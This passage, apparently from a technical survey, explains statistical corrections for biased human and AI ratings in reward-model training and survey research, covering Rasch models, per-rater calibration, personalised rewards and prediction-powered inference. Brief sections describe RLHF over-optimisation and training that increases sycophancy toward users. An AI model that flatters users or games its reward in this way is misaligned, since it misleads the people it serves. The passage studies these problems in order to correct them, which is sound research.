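In a version of the experiment with noisy labels, the gold model's scores determined only the probability of each choice, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The peak still followed roughly the same curve. This is reassuring about slips such as a wrong click, but it is weak evidence about a taste for sympathy, because the noise didn't systematically favor any kind of answer. The same gold model also supplied both the labels and the measure of success, so if it overvalued sympathy, sympathetic answers would have counted as a real improvement.

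More comparisons bring a reward model closer to the annotators' judgments, which helps only as far as those judgments match the affected people's. In the driving example, a reward model with unlimited data would score A exactly 0.3 higher than B. If B is worth 0 to the affected people and A is worth −0.2, their average outcome falls from −0.10 before training to −0.19 after it, while the average reward rises throughout. The outcome doesn't improve even at first, because the annotators and the affected people disagree about the only difference between the answers. In practice they would agree about many other things, such as whether an answer makes sense, so training could help at first and do harm later.

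The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits over-optimisation, but it also preserves that model's leanings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested training that replaces this penalty with a reward for varied output. This training was fragile and very sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each training step. At 2.8 billion parameters, higher learning rates consistently led to rapid over-optimisation. Training with the usual penalty stayed stable at 6.9 billion parameters and changed the model only a little. Xiao and colleagues' practical method also rewards variety, but it keeps a comparison with the starting model for answers to which that model gives a low probability.

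### When errors shrink

Errors can also shrink when ratings are pooled, because independent tastes that point in different directions largely cancel. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5, half the annotators have a taste of +1 for its style, and the other half have a taste of −1. The first half choose A 82% of the time and the second half 38%, which averages 60%. The fitted gap is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly but understates the difference.

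Mistakes about the size of a gap are also less harmful than mistakes about its direction. Suppose affected people favour B by 0.2 and annotators favour it by only 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes B 52% of the time instead of 55%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes B 73% of the time instead of 88%. But with $\beta = 0.01$, it writes B more than 99.9% of the time whichever scores it learns from, so the annotators' error has almost no effect. In the original example, where annotators favoured the wrong answer, a weaker penalty (lower $\beta$) only made things worse.

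Developers can also adjust the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of answers that agree with the user stops training from increasing sycophancy, and they derive the smallest change to the trained model that achieves this. In the example with the rare high-scoring answers, the amount is $0.1 \times \log(m_1/m_0)$, or about 0.27. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult when users only hint at their beliefs. The developer must also know which bias to look for.

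Collecting new comparisons during training reduces the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. As training changes the language model, its answers become unlike those in the original data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Wolf and colleagues therefore repeated the whole process four times, each time collecting labels on the latest model's answers. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and combining the new comparisons with all earlier ones worked best. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small (the language model had 410 million parameters), and a gold model again both supplied the labels and defined success. If human annotators overvalued sympathy by half a point, each new round would correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but the new labels would still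 overrate sympathetic answers by the same half point.

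## Correction by modelling the raters

Three annotators use a scale from 0 to 100 to score two answers to the woman who wants her father to stop driving. The first gives answer A 70 and answer B 60, the second gives 80 and 70, and the third gives 60 and 50. Their averages are 65, 75 and 55, so the second annotator is 10 points more generous than the panel average of 65 and the third is 10 points stricter. Subtracting these offsets leaves all three with 70 for A and 60 for B.

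A developer can make this correction without collecting new data if the dataset records who gave each rating and the annotators scored some of the same answers. More elaborate methods extend the idea to categories, uneven rating scales and reward models.

### Estimating labels and error rates in turn

Offsets don't apply when annotators choose a category, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Dawid and Skene published the classic model for this case in 1979. It assumes that each comment has one true label and that each annotator has fixed error rates. If we knew the true labels, we could find the error rates by counting. If we knew the error rates, we could work out how likely each label is. We know neither, so the method alternates between them:

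1. Take the majority vote as the provisional label of each comment.
2. For each annotator, count how often she calls provisionally toxic comments toxic, and how often she calls the others toxic.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Count again using these probabilities, so that a comment with a 14% chance of being toxic counts as 0.14 of a toxic comment and 0.86 of a harmless one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

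Suppose 30% of comments are toxic and the current error rates are as follows.

| Annotator | Calls toxic comments toxic | Calls harmless comments toxic | Answer for this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | Not toxic |
| Ben | 70% | 40% | Toxic |
| Cleo | 95% | 50% | Toxic |

The probability that the comment is toxic is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.14$$

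The majority voted "toxic", but both votes came from people who often call harmless comments toxic, so the model favours Ana's answer.

Multiplying the rates like this is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose Ben and Cleo learned from the same examples and always give the same answer. The model can then fit the data perfectly with error rates of zero for both of them and every disagreement with Ana treated as her error. The correction then makes their shared mistakes look more certain than a simple vote would.

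The model fits the data just as well if we swap the labels "toxic" and "not toxic" and change every annotator's error rates to match. To choose between the two versions, we have to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong, which we can't check with this method. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the version that fits this assumption.

### Separating severity from the thing rated

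Many ratings use ordered answers, such as "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". Developers often convert these to 1, 2 and 3 and average them, as if the steps between answers were equally large. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Liddell and Kruschke showing that this distorts estimates in a way that more data cannot fix.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, treats each step separately. Suppose rater $j$ answers question $q$ about comment $i$. The model gives the odds that she chooses answer $k$ instead of the answer just below it:

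$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta_i - \delta_q - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how hateful the comment is, and $\delta_q$ is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for "Does this call for genocide?" than for "Is this disrespectful?". The rater's severity, $\alpha_j$, is how hard it is to get a more hateful rating from her, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between one answer and the next. Severity acts as a negative offset on the log-odds scale, and the model has no rater slope.

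Suppose $\theta_i = 2$, $\delta_q = 0.5$ and the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is 1. If a rater with zero severity chooses one of these two answers, the log-odds that it is "strongly agree" are 0.5, a probability of 62%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 38%. The model attributes this difference to the raters' severity and leaves the comment's score unchanged.

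Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this model to compare AI raters with people. Their data were 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from general sentiment to genocide. For much of the analysis, they estimated the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty from the human ratings, held those values fixed, and estimated the severity of nine language models.

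All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. In a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), and so closer to the human raters.

A single severity figure hides differences between questions. Given their overall severity, the models were more likely than expected to say that a comment was hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the severe questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly. Subtracting each model's average severity wouldn't remove this pattern.

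The models also used some rating scales inconsistently. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the estimated steps were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably require a more hateful comment. Yet agreement between models on the violence question was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, which would normally look reassuring.

Reversing the order of the questions made most models rate more severely, but the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

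Severity also depended on whom a comment targeted. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol could detect these shared tendencies because human ratings had already fixed the comments' scores. If they had used only the models' ratings, the comments about Muslims would have received higher hatefulness scores. A scale they fitted to the models' ratings alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did (a correlation of 0.92), but a high overall correlation does not rule out errors on one kind of comment.

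These results come from one dataset, mostly in English, and each model rated each comment only once under each condition. Human ratings are also the standard, so any model that avoided an error people share would appear biased.

### PEBS: a slope and an offset for each rater

PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) applies a similar correction to reward models. It uses a reward model's score for an answer to predict the score a particular person will give that answer. Raj presented PEBS in a single-author workshop paper in 2026, so its results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

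The first step is to train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. For each rater, PEBS then fits a line that converts the reward model's score $r_i$ into the rater's own score:

$$y_{ij} = a_j r_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

The slope $a_j$ is now in points per unit of reward, and $b_j$ is again the rater's offset. In PRISM, some raters supplied only six scores, and a line fitted to six points can be far off. PEBS therefore moves each rater's slope and offset towards the average over all raters. For the offset,

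$$\hat b_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j \hat b_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar b, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{T}{T + V_j}$$

where $\hat b_j$ is the rater's own fitted offset, $\bar b$ is the average offset, $T$ is the variance of true offsets between raters, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate, also expressed as a variance. The formula for the slope is the same. To find $T$, PEBS takes the variance of the fitted values across raters and subtracts the part that uncertainty alone would produce.

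Raj estimates that $T$ is about 116 for offsets and that individual scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 23.5. If each rater's reward scores are centred on zero, $V_j$ is $23.5^2$ divided by the number of ratings she gave. The table shows the result for a rater whose fitted offset is 20 points above average.

| Number of ratings | Weight on her own offset | Offset after shrinkage |
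|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.56 | +11 |
| 20 | 0.81 | +16 |
| 100 | 0.95 | +19 |

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters by fitting the lines to some of each person's scores and predicting the rest. The error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual scores, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Correction | Prediction error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
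| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| Separate slope and offset, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The improvement is small, about 2 points out of 100. Most of it comes from treating raters separately, and shrinkage adds the rest. The gain falls to 7.55% when PEBS predicts each person's latest scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicts scores from an unseen conversation. P-GenRM, a competing method that matches users to learned prototypes, achieved 8.13% on that last test.

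PEBS beat the common line once a rater had given about five scores, but did worse with three. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. The method can do the most harm to people with few ratings or unusual habits, because it moves them towards the average even when their difference is real. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when decisions depend on them.

Demographic information could not replace the individual estimates. Age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences in slopes and offsets. Only the association between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. A developer who corrected ratings by gender instead of by individual rater would therefore lose nearly all of the benefit.

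### Why the preferred answer stays the same

PEBS did not improve the reward model's ability to pick the answer a rater preferred. Accuracy was 0.6834 before and after the correction. It had to stay the same, because the correction applies the same line to both answers. For one rater, the corrected score of A is higher than that of B when

$$a_j r_A + b_j > a_j r_B + b_j$$

The offset cancels, which leaves $a_j(r_A - r_B) > 0$. If the slope is positive, this is true exactly when $r_A > r_B$, which is the same condition as before the correction. The same argument applies to choosing the best of any number of answers. Only a negative slope could reverse the order. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't change the measured accuracy.

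Most of PEBS's gain also doesn't help a developer choose between two answers, because it comes from knowing that some people give high scores to everything. Correcting only the offsets reduced the prediction error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they contained no information about the answers.

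The slope can still matter because it changes the gap between two scores, and RLHF can turn a modest gap into a strong tendency. The average Bradley–Terry penalty on new comparisons was 5.7% lower with PEBS, but the median comparison hardly changed, and most of the gain came from a minority of raters. Raj describes these raters as having unusual offsets, which is puzzling because offsets cancel in comparisons.

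In a separate experiment, Raj trained a language model with corrected and uncorrected rewards. Training with the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model's KL divergence from its starting version reached 1, while training with the corrected reward stayed stable. This suggests that calibration can matter in practice even when it doesn't change any rankings.

PEBS also failed with some base models, the language models from which reward models are built, in a test on HelpSteer2. This dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj used its five scoring attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, in place of raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The error also fell for Mistral-Small, but the result was too uncertain to count as an improvement.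 With reward models trained to predict verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% to 43% for all four base models.

The two failing models gave nearly the same coherence score to every answer, which may have left too little variation to fit a slope, but Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause. With real raters, PEBS improved predictions for all three reward models tested, on both PRISM and the PluriHarms harm ratings. The HelpSteer2 results are therefore a reason to check the reward model before applying the correction, but they aren't direct evidence that PEBS fails with real raters.

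### A separate reward function for each rater

Calibration assumes that raters agree on which answers are better and differ only in how they use the scale. If one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a shared reward model gives both styles nearly the same score, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out. Adjusting those scores with an offset or a positive slope can't recover either preference. The developer needs a reward model that can rank the answers differently for different people.

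The simplest approach is to train one model per demographic group, but members of a group often disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes training one model per person as ideal in theory, if every person supplies enough data. A compromise is a shared model that either takes the user's identity as an extra input or infers a summary of the user's tastes from a few past choices.

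Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed a compromise called low-rank reward modeling. It learns a small number of reward functions that everyone shares, and gives each person her own weights:

$$r_j(y) = w_{j1}R_1(y) + w_{j2}R_2(y) + \dots + w_{jB}R_B(y)$$

The weights are never negative and add up to one. Suppose $R_1$ measures sympathy and $R_2$ measures practical detail. Answer A scores 1 for sympathy and 0 for practical detail, and answer B scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 prefers A, while someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 prefers B. The developer needs only a few comparisons from a new user, because the reward functions already exist and only the weights have to be estimated. In practice, the functions don't have such clear meanings.

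Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model. Two earlier personalised methods, VPL and PAL, reached 61.4% and 64.9%. A few comparisons therefore seemed to be enough to learn a person's tastes.

But a fault in how LoRe's released code prepared the data affected the published figures. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues learned this from correspondence with the LoRe team and report it in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026). The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could pick the right answer by recognising the punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the fault, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

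They then built their own version, in which each person's weights are the sum of a shared part and a personal part. Weights can be negative, so one person can dislike what another likes. On Community Alignment, this version was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, but all the gain came from the shared part. Deleting the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Restricting the analysis to people who had made at least 200 comparisons didn't help, and neither did fitting personal weights for new users. There was no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

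A method that can't detect personal tastes would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on simulated users with opposing preferences. Each user's own reward function predicted 91% of that user's choices, compared with 52% for one shared function. The method also recovered strong opposing preferences that the researchers had added to PRISM's data. So it would probably have found large, consistent differences between people, at least if they were similar in form to the ones tested. But it could have missed weaker differences, or tastes not captured by the single reward model used to represent the answers.

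Simulated raters can make personalisation look easier than it is. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also combines shared reward functions with personal weights. It added AI-generated preferences to PRISM so that each prompt had preferences for 50 users. A method that succeeds on such data can learn the differences the AI produced, but people's choices may be less consistent or differ in other ways.

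Even a perfect model of an annotator's preferences may not match those of the user she is rating for. If she likes sympathetic answers, her reward model will preserve that taste. The developer wants this when the annotator is the user, but when she is rating on behalf of the woman with the driving problem, her taste is an error, and a more accurate model of her will reproduce it more closely.

### Why ratings alone cannot reveal shared bias

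In the opening example, all three annotators agreed on 70 for A and 60 for B once their offsets were removed. Suppose all three overrate A by 15 points because they like its sympathetic opening. Then the true values are 55 for A and 60 for B, so B is better.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 70 | 60 |
| Second annotator | 80 | 70 |
| Third annotator | 60 | 50 |
| After removing offsets | 70 | 60 |
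| Truth, if there is no shared bias | 70 | 60 |
| Truth, if all overrate A by 15 | 55 | 60 |

Nothing in the first three rows shows which of the last two is correct. To prove that no method can do better, recall the general formula for a rating:

$$y_{ij} = a_j\theta_i + b_j + c_i + d_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

For each item, choose any number $t_i$ and imagine a second world in which

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - t_i, \qquad c_i' = c_i + t_i, \qquad d_{ij}' = d_{ij} + (a_j - 1)t_i$$

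while the offsets, slopes and chance errors stay the same. The ratings in this world are

$$a_j(\theta_i - t_i) + b_j + (c_i + t_i) + d_{ij} + (a_j - 1)t_i + e_{ij} = y_{ij}$$

because the terms containing $t_i$ add up to zero. Slopes average one over all possible raters, so the change to $d_{ij}$ averages zero, as rater-by-item error must. The second world therefore satisfies every rule of the model and produces exactly the same ratings, although the true values are different.

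Any method that uses only the ratings and the raters' identities must give the same estimate in both worlds. Since the true values differ by $t_i$, the estimate must be wrong in one of them by at least half of $|t_i|$, which is 7.5 points for answer A. More annotators, more answers or repeated ratings don't help, because the two worlds would produce the same additional ratings. Comparisons don't help either, since each annotator's choice depends on the difference between two such ratings.

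A method can get around this only by making a further assumption about the errors. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for panels of AI judges. If quality and length both influence the judges' scores, but to different degrees for different judges, CARE can under certain conditions use the correlations between judges to separate the two influences. The correlations don't show which influence is quality, so by default the version for continuous scores assumes it is the one responsible for the most shared variation. If every judge responds more strongly to length than to quality, this version will treat length as quality.

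The assumption often seems good enough. Across 12 benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. When it might fail, they suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to identify the quality factor.

Human ratings can serve this purpose only if people don't share the judges' bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test for deciding whether an AI model can replace human annotators. It acknowledges that a model that repeats people's mistakes will agree with them, and that this limits every test that uses human labels as its reference. In its simulations, when only the humans were biased, a model that outperformed them agreed with them less and passed the test less often.

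In the driving example, the developer would need information from someone who doesn't share the annotators' taste for sympathy. The woman who asked the question could provide it by scoring the two answers herself.

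## Correction by asking the people affected or a second kind of informant

If the woman who wants her father to stop driving gives answer A 55 points and answer B 60, her scores suggest that the three annotators' ratings share an error of 15 points. But a developer can't ask every user about every answer, and a researcher who studies three-year-olds can't ask the children at all.

A small amount of outside information can still correct many ratings. A researcher can add an informant whose errors have different causes, such as a teacher when the first informant is the child's mother. A researcher can also collect direct ratings from a sample of the people affected and use them to correct the remaining proxy ratings.

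### What a teacher's rating adds

Let $m$ be a mother's rating of her child, $t$ the teacher's rating and $w$ the mother's mental health, with higher values meaning better health. If the mother's health affects her own rating but not the teacher's errors, then

$$m = \theta + \lambda w + e_m, \qquad t = \theta + e_t$$

The covariance of two variables measures how far they rise and fall together. The mother's rating varies with her health partly because the child's true state does and partly because of contamination. The teacher's rating varies with it only for the first reason:

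$$\mathrm{cov}(m,w) = \mathrm{cov}(\theta,w) + \lambda\,\mathrm{var}(w), \qquad \mathrm{cov}(t,w) = \mathrm{cov}(\theta,w)$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown real association, so

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(m,w) - \mathrm{cov}(t,w)}{\mathrm{var}(w)}$$

In the Millennium Cohort Study, the association was 0.299 for mothers' ratings and 0.071 for teachers' and interviewers' ratings, which gives $\lambda = 0.228$. This value of $\lambda$ is an illustration, not an estimate from the paper by Del Bono and colleagues, whose coefficients are also adjusted for the child's test results and the mother's schooling.

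The formula relies on three assumptions. The table shows how the answer would change if each one failed, using invented amounts.

| Assumption | Example of failure | Correct $\lambda$ instead of 0.228 |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's errors are unrelated to the mother's health | What mothers tell teachers adds 0.05 to the teachers' association | 0.278 |
| Both rate the same underlying skill | Children of distressed mothers really do behave worse at home, which accounts for 0.10 of the gap | 0.128 |
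| Both use the same scale | Teachers' scores move only two thirds as much as mothers' for the same real difference | 0.19 |

The last example is close to the earlier figures for hyperactivity at age 11, where true skill accounted for 41% of the variance in parents' ratings and 18% in teachers'. If we scale both sets of ratings to a standard deviation of one, the slopes are the square roots of these shares, 0.64 and 0.43, so the teachers' slope is about two thirds of the parents'.

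Del Bono and colleagues don't need equal scales because they also use ratings from other years. Let $t'$ be the rating of a different teacher in another year, and let the mother's rating be $m = a\theta + \lambda w + e_m$. In simplified form,

$$\mathrm{cov}(m,w) = a\,\mathrm{cov}(t,w) + \lambda\,\mathrm{var}(w)$$

$$\mathrm{cov}(m,t') = a\,\mathrm{cov}(t,t') + \lambda\,\mathrm{cov}(w,t')$$

The researchers can estimate everything here except $a$ and $\lambda$ from the data, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. This works if contamination in parents' ratings is independent of contamination in teachers' ratings, and if teachers in different years don't share errors. Anything two teachers' ratings have in common must then come from the child.

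### Checking the assumptions

Teachers' errors could be related to mothers' health if children of distressed mothers tended to get harsher teachers. To check this, Del Bono and colleagues compared children within the same school and, at age 7, children with the same teacher, whose harshness affects all their ratings. The association between the mother's health and the teacher's rating was 0.090 overall, 0.075 within schools and 0.101 among children with the same teacher. It hardly changed, so this kind of sorting is probably not a serious problem. But these comparisons can't detect a mother's influence on what the teacher thinks of her child.

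The results depend mainly on whether parents influence teachers, and even a little influence would matter. In the simulated policy that helps mothers and children equally, a correlation of only 0.1 between teachers' errors and mothers' health raised contamination's share of the measured gain at age 11 from 13% to 18%. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors of teachers in different years lowered that share only to 11.5%.

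### What the correction changed

The table shows how much a child's noncognitive skills at age 11 improve, in standard deviations, after an improvement of one standard deviation at age 3.

| Ratings used | Improvement in mother's mental health | Improvement in child's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| All, with correction | 0.102 | 0.465 |
| Parents' only | 0.051 | 0.533 |
| All, without correction | 0.049 | 0.488 |
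| Teachers' and interviewers' only | 0.047 | 0.009 |

Estimates based on parents' ratings alone understate the mother's influence and make the child's skills look more persistent than they are. Pooling all the ratings left the estimate of the mother's influence just as low, so a second informant helps only if the analysis separates the two informants' errors.

When skills are measured only by teachers' and interviewers' ratings, early skills appear to have almost no effect on later ones. This is hard to believe, and it probably happens because a different person rates the child each time. If a lenient rater scores a boy at age 3 and a harsh one scores him at age 11, his skills will seem to have fallen sharply.

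The corrected estimate is also less certain. Its standard error is 0.031, twice that of the parents-only model, so the mother's influence could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.16.

Many surveys have only one informant. For these, Del Bono and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different assumed amounts of contamination, or using a second informant for some of the children. They also suggest *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of an invented person that every rater scores. If a mother gives an invented boy 7 for unhappiness when the average rater gives him 5, we can subtract 2 from her score of 6 for her son. But this only corrects for how she uses the scale. If her low mood affects how she sees her son but not how she sees the invented boy, she will score the invented boy normally and the correction will be zero. Kinghorn and Afentou's raters showed no sign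 of projecting their own lives onto invented people, so vignettes may not correct the error that matters here.

### A validation sample

Sometimes the affected people can answer, but asking all of them would cost too much. Suppose a health service has carers' ratings of 10,000 patients' quality of life, with an average of 60 out of 100. It picks 400 of these patients at random and asks them to rate their own quality of life. Their ratings are on average 8 points higher than their carers' ratings, and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. The corrected average is 60 + 8 = 68, with a standard error of about $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$.

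The health service doesn't need to know why carers rate too low, and it doesn't matter if they all make the same mistake. Random selection makes the 400 differences representative of those for the other 9,600 patients, apart from chance. This makes a validation sample more dependable than a second informant, provided the patients' answers are right.

However, the carers' ratings may add little. If both kinds of rating have a standard deviation of 20, the differences between them also have a standard deviation of 20 only when the correlation is 0.5. The 400 direct ratings alone would then also give a standard error of 1, so the 10,000 proxy ratings would not have made the estimate more precise.

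*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does better by giving the proxy ratings an adjustable weight, $\eta$ (eta):

$$\text{corrected average} = \eta \times (\text{average of all proxy ratings}) + \text{average of } (\text{direct} - \eta \times \text{proxy})$$

The second average covers only the 400 patients who answered. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a nearly identical formula and notes that the result is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the proxies are biased. The table shows how many direct ratings alone would give the same precision, assuming both kinds of rating have the same standard deviation.

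| Correlation between proxy and direct ratings | Proxies at full weight ($\eta = 1$) | Proxies at best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 306 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 526 |
| 0.9 | 1,724 | 1,799 |

Kroenke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between patients' and caregivers' depression scores. At that level, ratings from 10,000 caregivers are about as useful as asking 50 more patients. If the health service counts the caregivers' ratings at full weight, its estimate will be worse than if it had ignored them.

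The best weight also has to be estimated, which can make the result less accurate when the sample is small. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats direct ratings alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of direct ratings. This threshold is 0.05 for 400 ratings and 0.14 for 50. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the sample size in advance.

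If an AI model supplies the proxy ratings, the correction requires direct ratings that the model was not trained on. Otherwise, the model would fit the directly rated cases unusually well, and its errors on them would be smaller than its errors elsewhere. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow.

### Different corrections for different raters

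Adding 8 points to every rating corrects the overall average but not the error that depends on who does the rating. Suppose half the carers are heavily burdened and rate 12 points too low, while the others rate 4 points too low. After the correction, the first group's ratings are still 4 points too low and the second group's are 4 points too high. Comparing the two groups would still make the patients of burdened carers look 8 points worse off, relative to the others, than they really are.

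The health service could estimate a separate correction for each group, but that takes many more direct ratings. If it divides the 400 patients into eight groups of 50, each group's correction has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{50} \approx 2.8$. A comparison between two groups has a standard error of 4, so the service would usually miss a real difference of 5 points in carers' bias. A standard error of 1 in every group would require 3,200 direct ratings.

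*Regression calibration* uses the sample more economically by fitting one equation that predicts the direct rating from the proxy rating. In the example, the equation is

$$\text{predicted direct rating} = 38 + 0.5 \times \text{proxy rating}$$

A patient whose carer gives 40 gets a corrected score of 58, and one whose carer gives 80 gets 78. If the researcher wants to study how the carer's burden relates to patients' quality of life, the equation has to include burden too, because otherwise the differential error remains. The corrected scores also vary too little, with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, so a researcher using them would miss many of the patients who are doing very badly.

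A wrong equation can produce wrong results. *Design-based supervised learning*, which Egami and three colleagues introduced in 2023, protects against this by using the known probability of asking each patient. If $\hat g_i$ is the predicted rating, $s_i$ the direct rating, $\pi_i$ the probability of being asked, and $R_i$ is 1 for those who were asked and 0 for the others, the analysis uses

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(s_i - \hat g_i)$$

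Each patient in the example has a 4% chance of being asked. If the equation predicts 58 for a woman who then answers 66, her value becomes 58 + 8/0.04 = 258. That score is impossible on a 100-point scale, but she represents 25 patients, and the other 24 keep their uncorrected predictions. Averages over many patients are right even if the equation is poor, although a poor equation makes them less precise. The health service can also ask a larger share of the patients whose carers are burdened, as long as it records each patient's chance of being asked.

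### Correcting with imperfect labels

These methods treat the direct or expert label as correct. In AI annotation, however, developers often check a model's labels against those of ordinary annotators, who also make mistakes. Chew and Williams (2026) simulated this situation in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. They generated 50,000 items with automated scores, had two simulated annotators label a tenth of them, and sent some of those to an expert. They used these data to estimate an effect whose true size was 1.

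Estimates made by treating the automated scores, one annotator's ratings or the two annotators' majority vote as correct were 0.41 to 0.85 too low. None of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Design-based supervised learning didn't help when the majority vote was the reference, because both annotators tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

Chew and Williams therefore use the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then use those to correct the automated scores. This removed nearly all the bias. Using the expert's labels alone did too, but the two-step method had errors 17% smaller when the annotators were good and 10% smaller in a more realistic case. With poor annotators and few expert labels, the two methods had almost the same error.

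The expert should mostly check items on which the annotators disagree, but Chew and Williams advise also checking some on which the annotators agree. Otherwise, no one would notice when both make the same mistake.

The method still depends on the expert's accuracy. When Chew and Williams made the expert wrong in about 5% of cases, more often for items with high values of the variable under study, the estimate was 0.13 too low and only 78% of the intervals contained the true value.

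The method in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) can correct coding errors without a perfect reference. It needs only two fallible coders, but their errors must be independent and come from inattention rather than from the text's content. The method fails if, for example, the instructions define a speech as pro-immigration when it either values immigrants or favours looser rules, but the coders require both, because their errors then depend on the content. It would fail for the same reason if the coders preferred sympathetic answers.

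Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use three or more imperfect labels, for example from different language models. The models may all make more mistakes on some kinds of text, such as long or complicated ones, if the analysis accounts for those features. But among texts with the same features and the same true label, the models' mistakes must be independent. If the models all mislabel the same texts, the method can treat their shared mistake as correct. Egami and Shin recommend using models from different families and offer tests of the independence assumption. Where some trustworthy labels exist, they combine this method with one that uses those labels.

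### From an average to a reward model

Suppose AI judges choose the sympathetic answer A in 57% of 10,000 comparisons, while the affected people choose it in 45% of another 400. If the developer adds the 400 human choices to the training data, A's share falls only to 56.5%. The developer should instead estimate the AI judges' error and subtract it from the whole dataset.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for direct preference optimization. An AI judge also labels the human-labelled comparisons, so that each of them has two labels. The training penalty becomes

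$$\text{average penalty on AI labels} - \text{average of }(\text{penalty with AI label} - \text{penalty with human label})$$

where the second average covers only the human-labelled comparisons. Xia and colleagues also reweight these comparisons if the answers in them came from a different language model. They report that their methods came close to training entirely on human labels in experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate images.

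Training a reward model is still harder than estimating an average, because the scores have to be right for each kind of answer. If the 400 human comparisons cover 200 topics, the developer has two per topic, so the correction may be right on average but remove too much sympathy from answers about grief and too little from answers about driving.

A sample large enough for a survey can be too small for training. Even with 400 comparisons of the two driving answers alone, an estimate of 45% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 40% or 50%. With the penalty used earlier ($\beta = 0.1$), a model trained on a 40% share would write A about 2% of the time, and one trained on a 50% share would write it 50% of the time.

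The corrected penalty can also make a reward model overreact. When the AI judge chooses A and the person chooses B, replacing the label adds

$$-\log P(B) + \log P(A) = r_A - r_B$$
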